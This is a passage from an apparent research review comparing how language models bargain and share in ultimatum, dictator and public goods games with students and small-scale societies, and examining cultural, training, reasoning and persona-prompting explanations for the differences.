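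Atari and colleagues then gave each nation a similarity score by correlating its average answers with the model's across all the questions. Among the 49 nations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, similarity fell as distance grew (a correlation of −0.70). The scores correlated more strongly with income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85 for each). The model's answers may therefore track wealth at least as closely as they track Western culture.

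A similarity score based on correlation ignores the level of the answers, so it would be perfect even if a model rated every item two points higher than Americans do. The most similar nation can also be very different from the model. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main dimensions, the model was an outlier from every human population on two of the first four. They conclude that it is unlike any of the nations overall, although the ones it most resembles are WEIRD.

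Which population the model most resembles also depends on the task. In one test, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that belong together. WEIRD people tend to pair things of the same category (hair and beard), while others more often pair things used together (hair and shampoo). On this test, the model's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

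Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's civic and moral judgements with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and also found the closest match with WEIRD countries. But neither study included a bargaining game, so applying their results to offers and refusals is an extrapolation.

### People and models side by side

The next table compares five human populations with five models. Most of the human figures come from the fieldwork of Henrich and colleagues. The figures for GPT-4 come from Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, those for GPT-5 from Polachek and colleagues, and the rest from Araujo and Uhlig. A dash means these studies give no figure.

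| Population or model | Mean ultimatum offer | Mean dictator gift | Response to low offers | Response to hyper-fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in industrialised countries | 40–45% | 20–30% | Refuse 20% about half the time | Some refusals among students in Cairo |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 31% | Refused 2 of 56 offers, none of them 20% or less | – |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 32% | Refused none of 70 offers | No refusals |
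| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 20% | Refused 9 of 21 offers of 20% or less | – |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | – | Refused 8 of 30 offers of all sizes | Refused about as often as low offers |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 50% | Most common minimum 1%, with a second peak at 50% | – |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 31% | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | – | Average minimum 0.2% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | – | Average minimum 10% | – |
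| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | – | Average minimum 36% | – |

The last column is empty for every model because a stated minimum doesn't show whether a model would refuse hyper-fair offers. González Bonorino and colleagues used a better method for this, asking for a yes or no to every split from 0 to 100% in steps of ten and repeating the task 100 times.

The model in the GPT-5 row, which Polachek and colleagues label GPT-5.1, played under the Indian experiment's instructions, which encourage low offers. It looks like a typical student only when compared with students who played under more neutral instructions.

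### Averages that match by accident

Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44% looks like a typical student's, but it combines very generous offers for itself with very low offers when it advised a person. With 700 usable answers of the first kind and 800 of the second, the mean is

(700 × 83% + 800 × 10%) / 1,500 ≈ 44%

The result depends partly on how many answers of each kind Araujo and Uhlig could use. With 800 of each, the mean would have been about 46.5%. No population in the human experiments splits this way. The model has little in common with students who usually offer 40 to 50%, because it hardly ever makes offers in that range.

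The match would not point to the West even if the average were a fair summary, since the Orma also offered 44% and the Au 43%. Adding the dictator game doesn't settle the question either, because GPT-5 offered 45% as proposer and gave 31% as dictator, which is slightly above the usual range for students but almost exactly what the Orma did. The 31% is also an average of shares that varied widely, including 46% of a 20-rupee pie, 13% of 2,000 rupees and 27% of 20,000.

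GPT-4 is a useful case because its two figures come from the same study and it gave the same answer every time. The gaps between its offer and gift and those of each population add up to 25 points for the Orma, 31 for the Tsimane, about 32 for students (using the middle of each range) and 47 for the Hadza. By this crude measure GPT-4 is closest to the Orma, who are Kenyan herders, though still far from them. Concluding that it learned to bargain from the Orma would be absurd, and closeness to a Western average is equally weak evidence of where a model's behaviour comes from.

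The models with the lowest and highest average offers don't closely match any human population. GPT-5 mini's average offer is far below that of any of the fifteen small-scale societies, and below even the Indian villagers' 19%. Llama 3.2 3B's average offer is well above that of the Lamalera, the most generous group.

### A comparison with players from 59 countries

Mei and colleagues had the largest human sample, with 88,595 people. They tested March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, and ran each role 30 times. The human players, mostly college and high school students, had played the games on a teaching platform called MobLab. Mei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's behaviour is statistically indistinguishable from that of someone chosen at random from people in more than 50 countries.

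This finding does not rule out a specifically Western match, because the study pooled all its players and never compared the models with one country at a time. More than half of the 15,236 game sessions (8,687) took place in the United States, followed by Canada with 1,472 and Poland with 1,209. A model that resembles a random member of this pool could therefore also resemble an American student.

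"Indistinguishable" also has a narrow meaning here, because Mei and colleagues used the same kind of Turing test as Wang and colleagues, which rewards answers that are common among people. Averaged over the games, GPT-4's answer was more common than a random person's 45% of the time, less common 31% of the time, and tied the rest of the time. Mei and colleagues point out in a footnote that a judge who knew how the model played could identify one that always gave the most common human answer, because people's answers vary.

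The averages show a clear difference in the dictator game. People gave $25.68 out of $100, GPT-3.5 gave $35.17 and GPT-4 always gave $50. To turn choices like these into preferences, Mei and colleagues used a formula in which a player weighs her own payoff by b and the other player's by 1 − b. One version is

U = (b√own + (1 − b)√other)²

The square roots matter in the dictator game. If a player simply added up the two payoffs with equal weights, every division of $100 would be equally good. With the square roots, a player who weighs both payoffs equally prefers an even split. In general, the best choice for a dictator is to keep a share of

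b² / (b² + (1 − b)²)

The average human gift of $25.68 therefore corresponds to a b of about 0.63, compared with about 0.58 for GPT-3.5's average gift and exactly 0.5 for GPT-4's. Many of the human players gave nothing, so the human figure doesn't describe a typical person.

### What an even split earned

In the ultimatum game, by contrast, GPT-4's even split is consistent with self-interest. Its offer of $50 would have earned it $45.98 on average against the human responders, which means that about 92% of them would have accepted and the other 8% had set their minimum above half. Human proposers earned only $33.51 on average, largely because responders refused so many of their offers. In Mei and colleagues' analysis, a purely selfish weight (b = 1) fits behaviour in this game best. Only the dictator game shows that GPT-4 would also give away half when it had nothing to gain.

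These responders were unusually strict. Randomly paired human players would have reached agreement 69% of the time, a refusal rate of 31%. That is nearly double the average in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, but much of the gap could come from the method, since the MobLab players stated in advance the minimum they would accept. The benchmark for "WEIRD behaviour" therefore varies between studies. A model whose threshold matched that of the MobLab players would look too strict beside students who had answered a single real offer.

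GPT-4 was more lenient than the MobLab players. Its most common minimum was $1, and fewer than a fifth of people set theirs that low. People most often set a minimum close to $50, where GPT-4 had its second peak. GPT-4 was therefore less lenient than its most common minimum suggests, and would have accepted about 77% of the human offers.

### More generous than Western players, and easier to please

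GPT-4's dictator gifts differ from those of WEIRD players in their distribution as well as their average. Students most often give nothing, whereas GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 always gave something. In this respect the models resembled the Tsimane, who also always gave something, most often 25%. The Orma most often gave half.

GPT-4o, the later model that Wang and colleagues tested, gave the same $50 and set its minimum acceptable offer at $1 every time. Western students are not known for being both this generous and this willing to accept low offers. The Ache of Paraguay come closer, at least in the ultimatum game, where they offered about half and refused nothing.

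Some models are more generous than WEIRD people and others are less generous, which is hard to reconcile with a shared Western norm. DeepSeek-R1 gave away almost nothing in the dictator game, though after a hint that this would earn the most. GPT-5 mini made tiny offers in the ultimatum game without such a hint.

Small changes to the prompt can also move a model from one human profile to another. When Mei and colleagues told GPT-4 the proposer's gender, it demanded more on average, whether the proposer was a man or a woman. It usually accepted $1 when told to play as a mathematician, and usually demanded $50 when told to play as a legislator. A single model can therefore resemble the Tsimane or a strict MobLab player depending on prompt details that have nothing to do with nationality.

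All of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. *BehaviorBench* compares each newer model with a mixed international group, so its scores can't show whether a Western subgroup would have been a better match.

### Why surveys and games can disagree

A model can give Western answers to values surveys without bargaining like a Westerner. The meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that survey values are a poor guide to how people bargain, too. Since a country's answers about authority or trust predict so little about the offers its people make, a model's answers to similar questions shouldn't be expected to predict much about its own offers.

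The survey score also averages over many subjects. After cleaning the data, Atari and colleagues had 262 variables, on subjects from migration to corruption. A model's answers could match those of Americans on nearly all of them but be unusual on how to divide $100, and its score would hardly change.

Models may also give more than people do because they have no money to lose. A person loses nothing by saying that sharing equally is right, but giving away $50 costs her $50. A model only produces text in both cases, so it might treat a dictator game much like a survey question about what a decent person would do. GPT-4's even split is roughly the gift that people approved of most in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, although the average person gives much less. Treating the game like a survey would explain how a model could resemble Westerners in a survey but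 give more than they do in a game.

The explanation is plausible for GPT-4 as a dictator, but nobody has tested it directly, and it does not cover models that give nothing. It also does not easily explain low acceptance thresholds. A model gains nothing by accepting $1 rather than refusing it, so if it simply acted out people's ideals, it would have no reason to accept an offer that many people consider unfair.

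A survey comparison uses national averages, whereas a model often repeats the same answer. Most of the variation in human offers is between members of the same group, so a model that always offers half can closely resemble some members of a population and hardly resemble the rest. Half is among the most common ultimatum offers of American students, the Orma, the Tsimane and the Hadza, so it is one of the least useful offers for telling these populations apart.

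## Where do the models' fairness norms come from?

A habit such as offering an even split could come from any stage of a language model's training. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train the base model to be a helpful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Many recent models also learn to reason at length before they answer.

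| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The culture of the training text | Base models already show the norm, and models trained on text from different countries bargain differently |
| Training as an agreeable assistant | Assistants give more and demand less than the base models they came from |
| Recall of published experiments | Behaviour changes when a familiar game looks unfamiliar, and stays the same when only the payoffs change |
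| Step-by-step reasoning about payoffs | Models give less when they reason for longer, and refuse an offer only when refusing pays |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A model might have learned from its training text that people usually offer 40 to 50%, and offer half because raters rewarded fair-sounding answers.

### Chinese-built and US-built models

If models absorb fairness norms from text, Chinese-built models should bargain differently from American ones, since they presumably learn from more Chinese text. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* ran the same ultimatum game on twelve small open models, eight of them from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Averaging its results gives an offer of 43% for the eight Chinese models and 42% for the other four, from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Offers from Alibaba's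 seven Qwen models ranged from 22 to 60%, so the developer's country explains almost none of the variation in offers in this sample.

In Wang and colleagues' dictator games, GPT-4o and the two Chinese models all gave more than people did, so these results don't divide the models by country either.

These comparisons are a weak test of the text explanation because Chinese developers also train their models on a lot of English text. None of these studies trains the same model separately on text from two cultures, which would be a better test.

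American developers' models also differ greatly from one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* had models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time. OpenAI's rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, while Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Written English can't have changed that much between these releases, so the companies' training methods are a more likely cause. The study can't identify which part of the training was responsible. Unlike GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano reasons before it answers, which could explain some of OpenAI's fall.

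Chinese and Western models differ in their moral judgements, but the differences don't follow a simple cultural pattern. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four Western models. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter about dilemmas involving institutions and more permissive about dilemmas between individuals. According to the study, content moderation in DeepSeek's Mandarin training explains this better than a general Chinese outlook does. If that is right, even a difference between Chinese and Western models can come from a developer's choices rather than the culture of the training text.

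### Base models and assistants

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is the most direct test of what assistant training does, because both have the same original training text. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 such pairs. They gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and measured how much probability it gave to each possible decision. The models did not play the games themselves. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide money that lost value every round.

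Base models predicted people's bargaining decisions better than models trained as assistants did in 75 of 79 comparisons. But the assistants did better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, and in 57 of 71 comparisons on simple games that people played only once. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training teaches models the behaviour that people approve of. This would make them worse at predicting retaliation and returned favours, which happen only after the first round.

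That conclusion combines equilibrium play with what people approve of, and the two can conflict. In the simple games, the assistants' predictions were closer than the base models' to the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the ultimatum game, the textbook equilibrium is an offer of almost nothing, but people approve of offers near half. The results therefore show that assistant training changes what models expect people to do, but not that it makes the models more generous.

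Shapira and colleagues also give a formula for how feedback can narrow a model's behaviour. The ideal result of standard feedback training is

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward / k)

where k controls how closely the model must stay to its base version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model playing dictator gives 50 with probability 40%, 30 with probability 30% and nothing with probability 30%. Its average gift is 29. If raters' rewards for these answers are 2, 1 and 0, and k is 0.5, the probabilities become about 90%, 9% and 1%, and the average gift rises to 48. A modest preference for fair-sounding answers could therefore turn a varied, human-looking set of gifts into the nearly constant even split of many assistants. Showing that this actually happened would require measuring the gifts of a base model and its assistant version.

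### Feedback and hyper-fair offers

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that human feedback may make some models too polite, which would explain why they offer more than half. They tested no base models, so they could not check this directly. Five of their six models were assistant-trained, and those five made average offers ranging from 7.5% to 68%. Feedback training in general can't explain such a wide range, although differences in how each company does it might.

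This suggestion also fits poorly with what people approve of. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, approval was highest for dictators who gave about half, so a model that had learned exactly what people approve of would give about half too. Feedback could still cause hyper-fair offers if it taught the model a broader habit of pleasing others, which the model then took too far in a game.

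An agreeable player should also be willing to accept little for itself. That fits the results of *LLM economicus?* and Corazzini and colleagues, where the models mostly showed more aversion to being ahead than people do and less to being behind. It doesn't fit the two models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment that offered more than half on average, Mistral 7B and the small Llama, because they also had the highest rejection thresholds.

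A helpful assistant might instead be generous with its own money and careful with its user's, as the large Llama was. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues found the same contrast in a dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026). They asked each model to advise "Player A", to take the role of Player A, or to play in the first person. The table shows the gifts estimated in their regressions.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing in the first person |
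|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |

Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout advised keeping nearly everything but gave away much more when they played. OLMo 2 and the ordinary Phi 4 recommended giving about half even as advisers, so not every model favors the user when advising. In a first-person prompt that Cook and colleagues reproduce, the user receives the money. Mistral Small gave less in the first person than when Player B was the recipient, so pleasing the user doesn't fully explain its giving.

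### Familiar games in disguise

Araujo and Uhlig base their case against recall on the models' stated reasons. Their answer format put the reason before the offer, so the reason could have influenced the offer. But a model can give the standard answer to a famous game without mentioning where it learned that answer.

Some of the reasons also draw on published research. Several mention Nash equilibrium, and some recommend "tit-for-tat", a strategy of copying the other player's last move that makes no sense in a game with one round. Cook and colleagues found that models often drew on research in this way when they explained their dictator gifts. Two models seem to have recalled the ultimatum game but drew opposite conclusions from it. Phi 4 justified giving 40% on the grounds that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game, but in this version of the dictator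 game a refusal would have left Phi 4 with everything. Gemma 3 made the same mistake to defend giving almost nothing, betting that the other player would accept a small amount.

Disguising a game tests whether models are recalling it, without relying on the reasons they give. When Cook and colleagues hid the social setting, for example by presenting the division as a currency exchange, the models moved towards self-interest. That shift may not mean the models failed to recall the game, because people also have less reason to be generous when changing money.

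*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) made a smaller change to the prisoner's dilemma by renaming the options. The larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, even with different payoffs. When the labels became Circle and Square, all four models in the study played an erratic mixture of the two. "Cooperate" implies approval as well as naming a famous option, so the new labels may have removed a moral cue. That explanation fits less well with another result, in which one model went from 2% cooperation to 100% when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task. This suggests that the model had defected because it recognised the game.

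Changing the payoffs of a familiar game is a stricter test. In one version of the ultimatum game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points out of 100. The responder should therefore refuse anything below 40, while a model that copies the usual human threshold would accept offers of about a third of the total. Offers of 33 and 37 therefore show whether a model is responding to the payoffs or copying the human threshold.

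Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold in the right place. It was the only model in the group with reasoning training, and it refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games. Qwen3 32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which the study interprets as a memorised human threshold. That interpretation is doubtful because the model showed no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memorised one should have been easiest to use. Accepting 33 and 37 also lost the model only 7 and 3 points, so rough arithmetic could produce the same answers.

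Other models seem to have neither copied people nor calculated the payoffs. Qwen3 8B accepted 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40, and Gemma 2 refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game.

### Giving less after reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence on reasoning. Its title comes from a study by Rand and colleagues (2012), which found that people who decided quickly were more likely to cooperate. That interpretation of human behaviour is still disputed.

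Li and Shirado began by having GPT-4o play a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all four. A contribution of 100 adds 200 to the pot but returns only 50 to the contributor, so a player always ends up with more by keeping the points. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, and 33% when it first had to write out fifteen steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced contributions by more than half.

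They then compared models from four companies, with and without built-in reasoning, running each of the six games 100 times. Three games measured cooperation and three measured punishment. The table shows the average dictator gift and how often each model contributed in the public goods game.

| Models | Gift without reasoning | Gift with reasoning | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
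|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% | 42% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47% | 30% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% | 28% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41% | 32% | 99% | 93% |

Gifts fell with reasoning in all four model families. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses one model with reasoning on and off, whereas o1 and GPT-4o may differ in other ways. With reasoning, Claude gave 9 points less but did not become selfish, since it still contributed to the public good almost every time.

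The results for refusals fit "calculated greed" less consistently than the results for gifts. If reasoning made models more selfish, they should accept lower offers. The average minimum they accepted fell slightly from 10% for GPT-4o to 7% for o1, but rose from 10% for DeepSeek-V3 to 22% for R1. Claude's minimum also rose. In the third-party punishment game, GPT-4o punished 98% of the time and o1 59%, while R1 punished slightly more often than V3.

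Reasoning also moved some gifts closer to the human average of about 28%. R1 gave almost exactly that on average, but its gifts varied little, whereas many people give nothing.

Li and Shirado suggest that feedback training produces the initial generosity. They trace the greed to reasoning techniques inspired by programs that beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiment tests neither idea. They also tell every model that it is taking part in a study, which could encourage recall.

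Cook and colleagues' results for Phi 4, in the table above, show that the effect depends on the prompt. As advisers, the two versions with reasoning training recommended giving 30% and 35%, while the ordinary version recommended 52%. When the models played Player A, all three gave about 45%.

Newer models may respond differently. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* includes a small check with Claude Opus 4.8. Even as a greedy proposer, the model offered half to fair and greedy responders, whichever reasoning method the prompt used, but it kept about 90% when the responder was selfless. A greedy player who expects low offers to be refused might well make the same offers.

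### Changing a model's generosity from inside

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks for the internal causes of giving in Llama 3.1 8B, a small assistant-trained model. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46% with a neutral prompt, 49% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker", and 22% when "selfish" replaced "generous".

The researchers recorded the model's internal activity, h, at the end of the generous and selfish prompts and calculated the difference:

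δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

They used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity into features, each with its own direction d. The score δ · d measures how much of the difference lies in that direction. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts that varied the amount of money or the wording, and kept only features that scored highly in the same direction every time. The 2,048 strongest made up 0.024% of all features.

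To test whether these features affect giving, researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced some feature values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of 328 features that are most active in multi-step reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics, reduced the gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing a similar number of features linked to quicker judgements reduced it by 1 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features reduced it by 0.6 points.

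The researchers also combined the features into a single direction. Adding it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt moved gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. Adding it also raised both offers and rejection thresholds in the ultimatum game, but had almost no effect on three number puzzles.

The features therefore help cause the model's giving. The same features influence its behavior in several games, which is some evidence against it recalling a separate published result for each one. A preference for equal division also seems to fit the results better than simple agreeableness, which should raise offers and lower acceptance thresholds.

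The features important for generosity include reasoning-related ones, which suggests that giving uses some of the same processing as deliberate tasks. This is in some tension with "spontaneous giving", but the features are labeled by when they are active in other tasks, so the labels don't show that the model deliberates before it gives.

The experiment studied only the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it can't show which stage of training created the features. Repeating it on the base version would help. If the base version had the same features and they had the same effect, the preference for equal division would probably come from the pretraining text. If the features were missing or had little effect, assistant training would be the better explanation.

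### Which explanations the evidence favours

Reasoning is the best-supported cause of smaller gifts, because switching it on makes the same model give less. It doesn't explain why models give so much without it. Assistant training is the most plausible source of that generosity, since it rewards approved answers and can make them nearly uniform, but the evidence is indirect. In famous games, recall of training text probably contributes too, though the ultimatum game results don't show that models have widely memorised a human threshold for accepting offers.

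Whether the culture of the training text affects how models bargain remains largely untested. The small differences between Chinese-built and US-built models are evidence against the simple idea that models follow the norms of the country where they were built, but all the models could still have learned the same norm from similar text. Separating the effect of the text from that of assistant training would require having base models and their assistant versions make their own offers and refusals in both familiar and disguised games.

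## Does telling a model to act as a member of a society reproduce that society's behaviour?

Telling a language model to answer as a member of a particular society usually changes what it offers and refuses, but it can still behave very differently from the real people. The Tsimane of Bolivia, for example, accepted every offer in the field experiments. A model that refuses fewer low offers when told to be Tsimane has moved closer to their behaviour, but it is still a poor substitute for them if it refuses two thirds of those offers. Something close to this happened in the most direct test so far.

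### Agents built from web pages

González Bonorino and colleagues built "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies. Anthropologists had already run the ultimatum game in five of them. As far as the researchers knew, the sixth, the Yanomami of the Amazon, had never played any games of this kind.

To make an agent, a program searched Google for the tribe's characteristics, downloaded the pages and cut them into passages of about 2,000 words. It then selected the most relevant passages, and a language model used them to write a cultural profile covering subjects like kinship, economic life and values. The profile became the system prompt for GPT-3.5, with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe.

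Each agent had $10 to divide, which the prompt described as worth a day's work. The agent played both proposer and responder, and in each role it answered yes or no to every whole-dollar offer 100 times. The table compares the responders' refusals with those of real people, using percentages calculated from the sums of the published counts.

| Society | People: refusals of 20% or less | Agent: refusals of 10% and 20% | Agent: refusals of an equal split |
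|---|---|---|---|
| Ache | 0 of 2 | 79% | 39% |
| Tsimane | 0 of 5 | 75% | 41% |
| Machiguenga | 1 of 10 | 54% | 43% |
| Hadza | 9 of 21 | 87% | 17% |
| Orma | no such offers | 77% | 46% |
| Yanomami | no experiments | 95% | 63% |

Some of the differences between the agents are in the expected direction. Among the five societies with field data, the Hadza agent refused low offers most often, as the real Hadza did. González Bonorino and colleagues report that it refused offers of 10 to 30% significantly more often than the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents, but their table of tests supports this only for the Machiguenga. The Hadza agent refused 77% of these offers and the Tsimane agent 68%, and chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.21). The Ache agent, at 73%, was also statistically indistinguishable from the Hadza agent. The agents therefore largely fail to reproduce the sharpest contrast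 in the human data, which is between the Hadza, who often punished low offers, and the Ache and Tsimane, who never did.

The agents' refusal rate is much further from the human rate. The field studies recorded very few very low offers, but the Tsimane also accepted many offers of up to 30%. Differences in method explain little of this gap. The agents answered in advance, and people refuse more often when they do the same, but only by about 13 percentage points in the human meta-analysis.

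GPT-3.5 also seems to have tended to refuse offers in general. Every agent refused a sizeable share of equal splits, and refusal rates for an offer of the whole $10 ranged from 17 to 62%. Without a profile, the model refused almost every offer up to and including half, which no Western population does. All six profiles therefore made it accept more often. For the five societies with field data, this moved the model towards the human results, but its starting point was so extreme that the change proves little.

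González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the high refusal rates might reflect real change, since an up-to-date profile could describe societies that now trade more than they did when the anthropologists visited. This is hard to reconcile with the refusals of equal splits, because people in market societies refuse low offers but rarely turn down half.

### What the agents offered

As proposers, most of the agents approved an offer of 60% of the money more often than any other. An agent could be willing to make several different offers, so the average of those it approved is a rough guide to what it considered suitable. That average is between 54 and 58% for the agents representing the five societies with field data. Real proposers in those societies offered between 26 and 48% on average. The Machiguenga agent's average is 57%, more than twice what the Machiguenga offered.

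The researchers found a highly significant association between society and proposers' answers, but their test compared how often the agents approved offers. The Machiguenga agent approved 330 of 1,100 offers and the Tsimane agent 181. One agent can approve more offers than another without favouring larger or smaller ones.

The results were worse in the dictator game, where the prompt asked whether the agent would accept a proposal to give away "at most" a certain amount. Every agent rejected at least 95% of the proposals, including equal splits. González Bonorino and colleagues base their main conclusion on the few times agents agreed to give nothing. The Tsimane agent agreed 21 times in 100, the Machiguenga agent 20, the Hadza agent 7 and the Ache agent 3. They say this pattern fits anthropological accounts of the Tsimane and the Machiguenga, who cooperate mainly within families.

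The agents' behaviour fits those accounts better than it fits the games. Real Tsimane dictators always gave something, and on average they gave more than the Hadza. The agents reversed this order, plausibly because they acted out their profiles, which say that Tsimane families are independent and that the Hadza share.

One published answer shows how this might work. The Hadza agent refused an offer of $6 out of $10 and explained that the Hadza value equality, so taking more than the proposer would be wrong. Real Hadza share food partly because they fear gossip, but they often made low offers in the games. A profile that calls them egalitarian leaves out the difference between sharing food in front of the camp and dividing money anonymously. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence of why it refused, because the prompt told agents to answer before giving their reasons.

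### What the model may already have read

The profiles draw mostly on outsiders' accounts. The search results for the Hadza include Wikipedia, a National Geographic encyclopedia entry, a radio story about gut bacteria and a blog post that calls their way of life "depression-proof". In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, a revised version of the same paper, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja acknowledge that Western writers produced most of this material and suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected from the groups themselves.

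A more serious problem is that GPT-3.5 may have seen the field results during training, since some web pages about these societies may mention how they played the ultimatum game. An agent could then reproduce a society's behaviour by repeating a published finding, without being able to work out how its members would act in a new situation. In the revised paper, González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge this problem and concede that their comparison fails a standard proposed by Ludwig and colleagues, which requires that the results used to check a model be absent from its training text. González Bonorino and colleagues reply that repetition can still be useful if it makes an agent more representative.

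That reply is reasonable for someone who only wants an agent to reproduce known behaviour, but it doesn't help predict how people will respond to a different game, a larger stake or a real contract.

Because the model may have seen the experiment's results in training, reproducing them is weaker evidence that it understands a society's norms, but failing to reproduce them is still informative. If the Ache agent had accepted every offer, we couldn't tell whether it had understood Ache norms or recalled the experiment. It refused most low offers, so it evidently did neither reliably.

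A better test would record the agent's prediction before anyone runs the experiment in that society. The Yanomami agent already provides such a prediction. It approved only 73 of 1,100 offers as proposer, and as responder it refused 91% of offers between 10% and 30%. González Bonorino and colleagues speculate that the Yanomami might avoid the games because exchange creates obligations. But the agent also refused most equal splits and accepted only four of 1,100 dictator proposals, so a simpler explanation is that this profile made GPT-3.5 reject nearly everything. Fieldwork with the Yanomami could show which explanation is right.

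GPT-3.5 is very old. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and saw no significant gains in reasoning or coherence, but those models are also from 2024 or earlier.

### Seventy thousand simulated respondents

The Global Preference Survey offers a much larger human benchmark. It asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries about six economic preferences. Two of these are close to what bargaining games measure:

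- **Altruism.** People rated how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything back, and said how much of an unexpected sum they would donate. This is nearest to a dictator's gift.
- **Negative reciprocity.** People rated how willing they were to punish someone who treated them unfairly, or who treated others unfairly, even at a cost to themselves. They also rated how readily they would take revenge. This is nearest to refusing an ultimatum offer and to punishing as a third party.

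*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* ran a virtual version of this survey with about 70,000 simulated people in 74 countries, each matched to a real respondent. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive ability, and the model answered each question separately, without access to its earlier answers. The study reports eight models, but two of them are GPT-4o mini, prompted once in local languages and once in English. The others include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and all are from 2025 or earlier.

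Every simulated person has a real counterpart, so the study can compare individuals as well as national averages. The table shows results for the two preferences closest to giving and refusing, averaged or summed over all eight sets of answers.

| Comparison with real respondents | Altruism | Negative reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where simulated and real answers rose together | 92% | 85% |
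| Rise in the real score for each point on the simulated score | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| The same, allowing for age, gender and cognitive ability | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Published country-level findings reproduced | 10 of 24 | 1 of 32 |

The first row shows that the models do better than guessing, which would produce about 50%. The second shows that they are little help in predicting a particular person. If one simulated person scores one point higher than another on altruism, the real person behind that score is likely to be only 0.08 points higher.

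Most of this weak agreement comes from demographics. Across all six preferences, controlling for age, gender and cognitive ability reduced it by about 78%, whereas controlling for country made almost no difference. The models seem to have learned broad patterns, such as women being somewhat more altruistic than men, and applied them in every country. Most simulations more than doubled that difference. In the real survey, women scored 0.10 points higher on altruism than comparable men, while the simulated gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.45.

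### Why countries came out worse than individuals

In this study, national averages were less accurate than individual answers, even though averaging normally removes noise. The researchers tried to reproduce 35 published findings about how preferences vary between countries. GPT-4o reproduced 13, the most of any model, and GPT-4o mini with local-language prompts reproduced one. A finding counted as reproduced if the correlation had the right sign and was significant at the 10% level. This would happen by chance about one time in twenty, so one success in 35 is no better than guessing.

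GPT-4o mini's result deserves less weight than the others because the code used in the first round of data collection mistakenly discarded the model's answers of zero and repeated the question until the model gave another number. Zero is a meaningful answer on these scales because a person completely unwilling to punish unfairness would choose it.

The simulations did worst on negative reciprocity, the willingness to punish unfair treatment. In the real survey, negative reciprocity was somewhat higher in countries farther from the equator (a correlation of 0.23). None of the simulations reproduced this, and three showed a significant correlation in the opposite direction. The only success was that GPT-3.5 reproduced the finding that negative reciprocity is higher in countries with more armed conflict.

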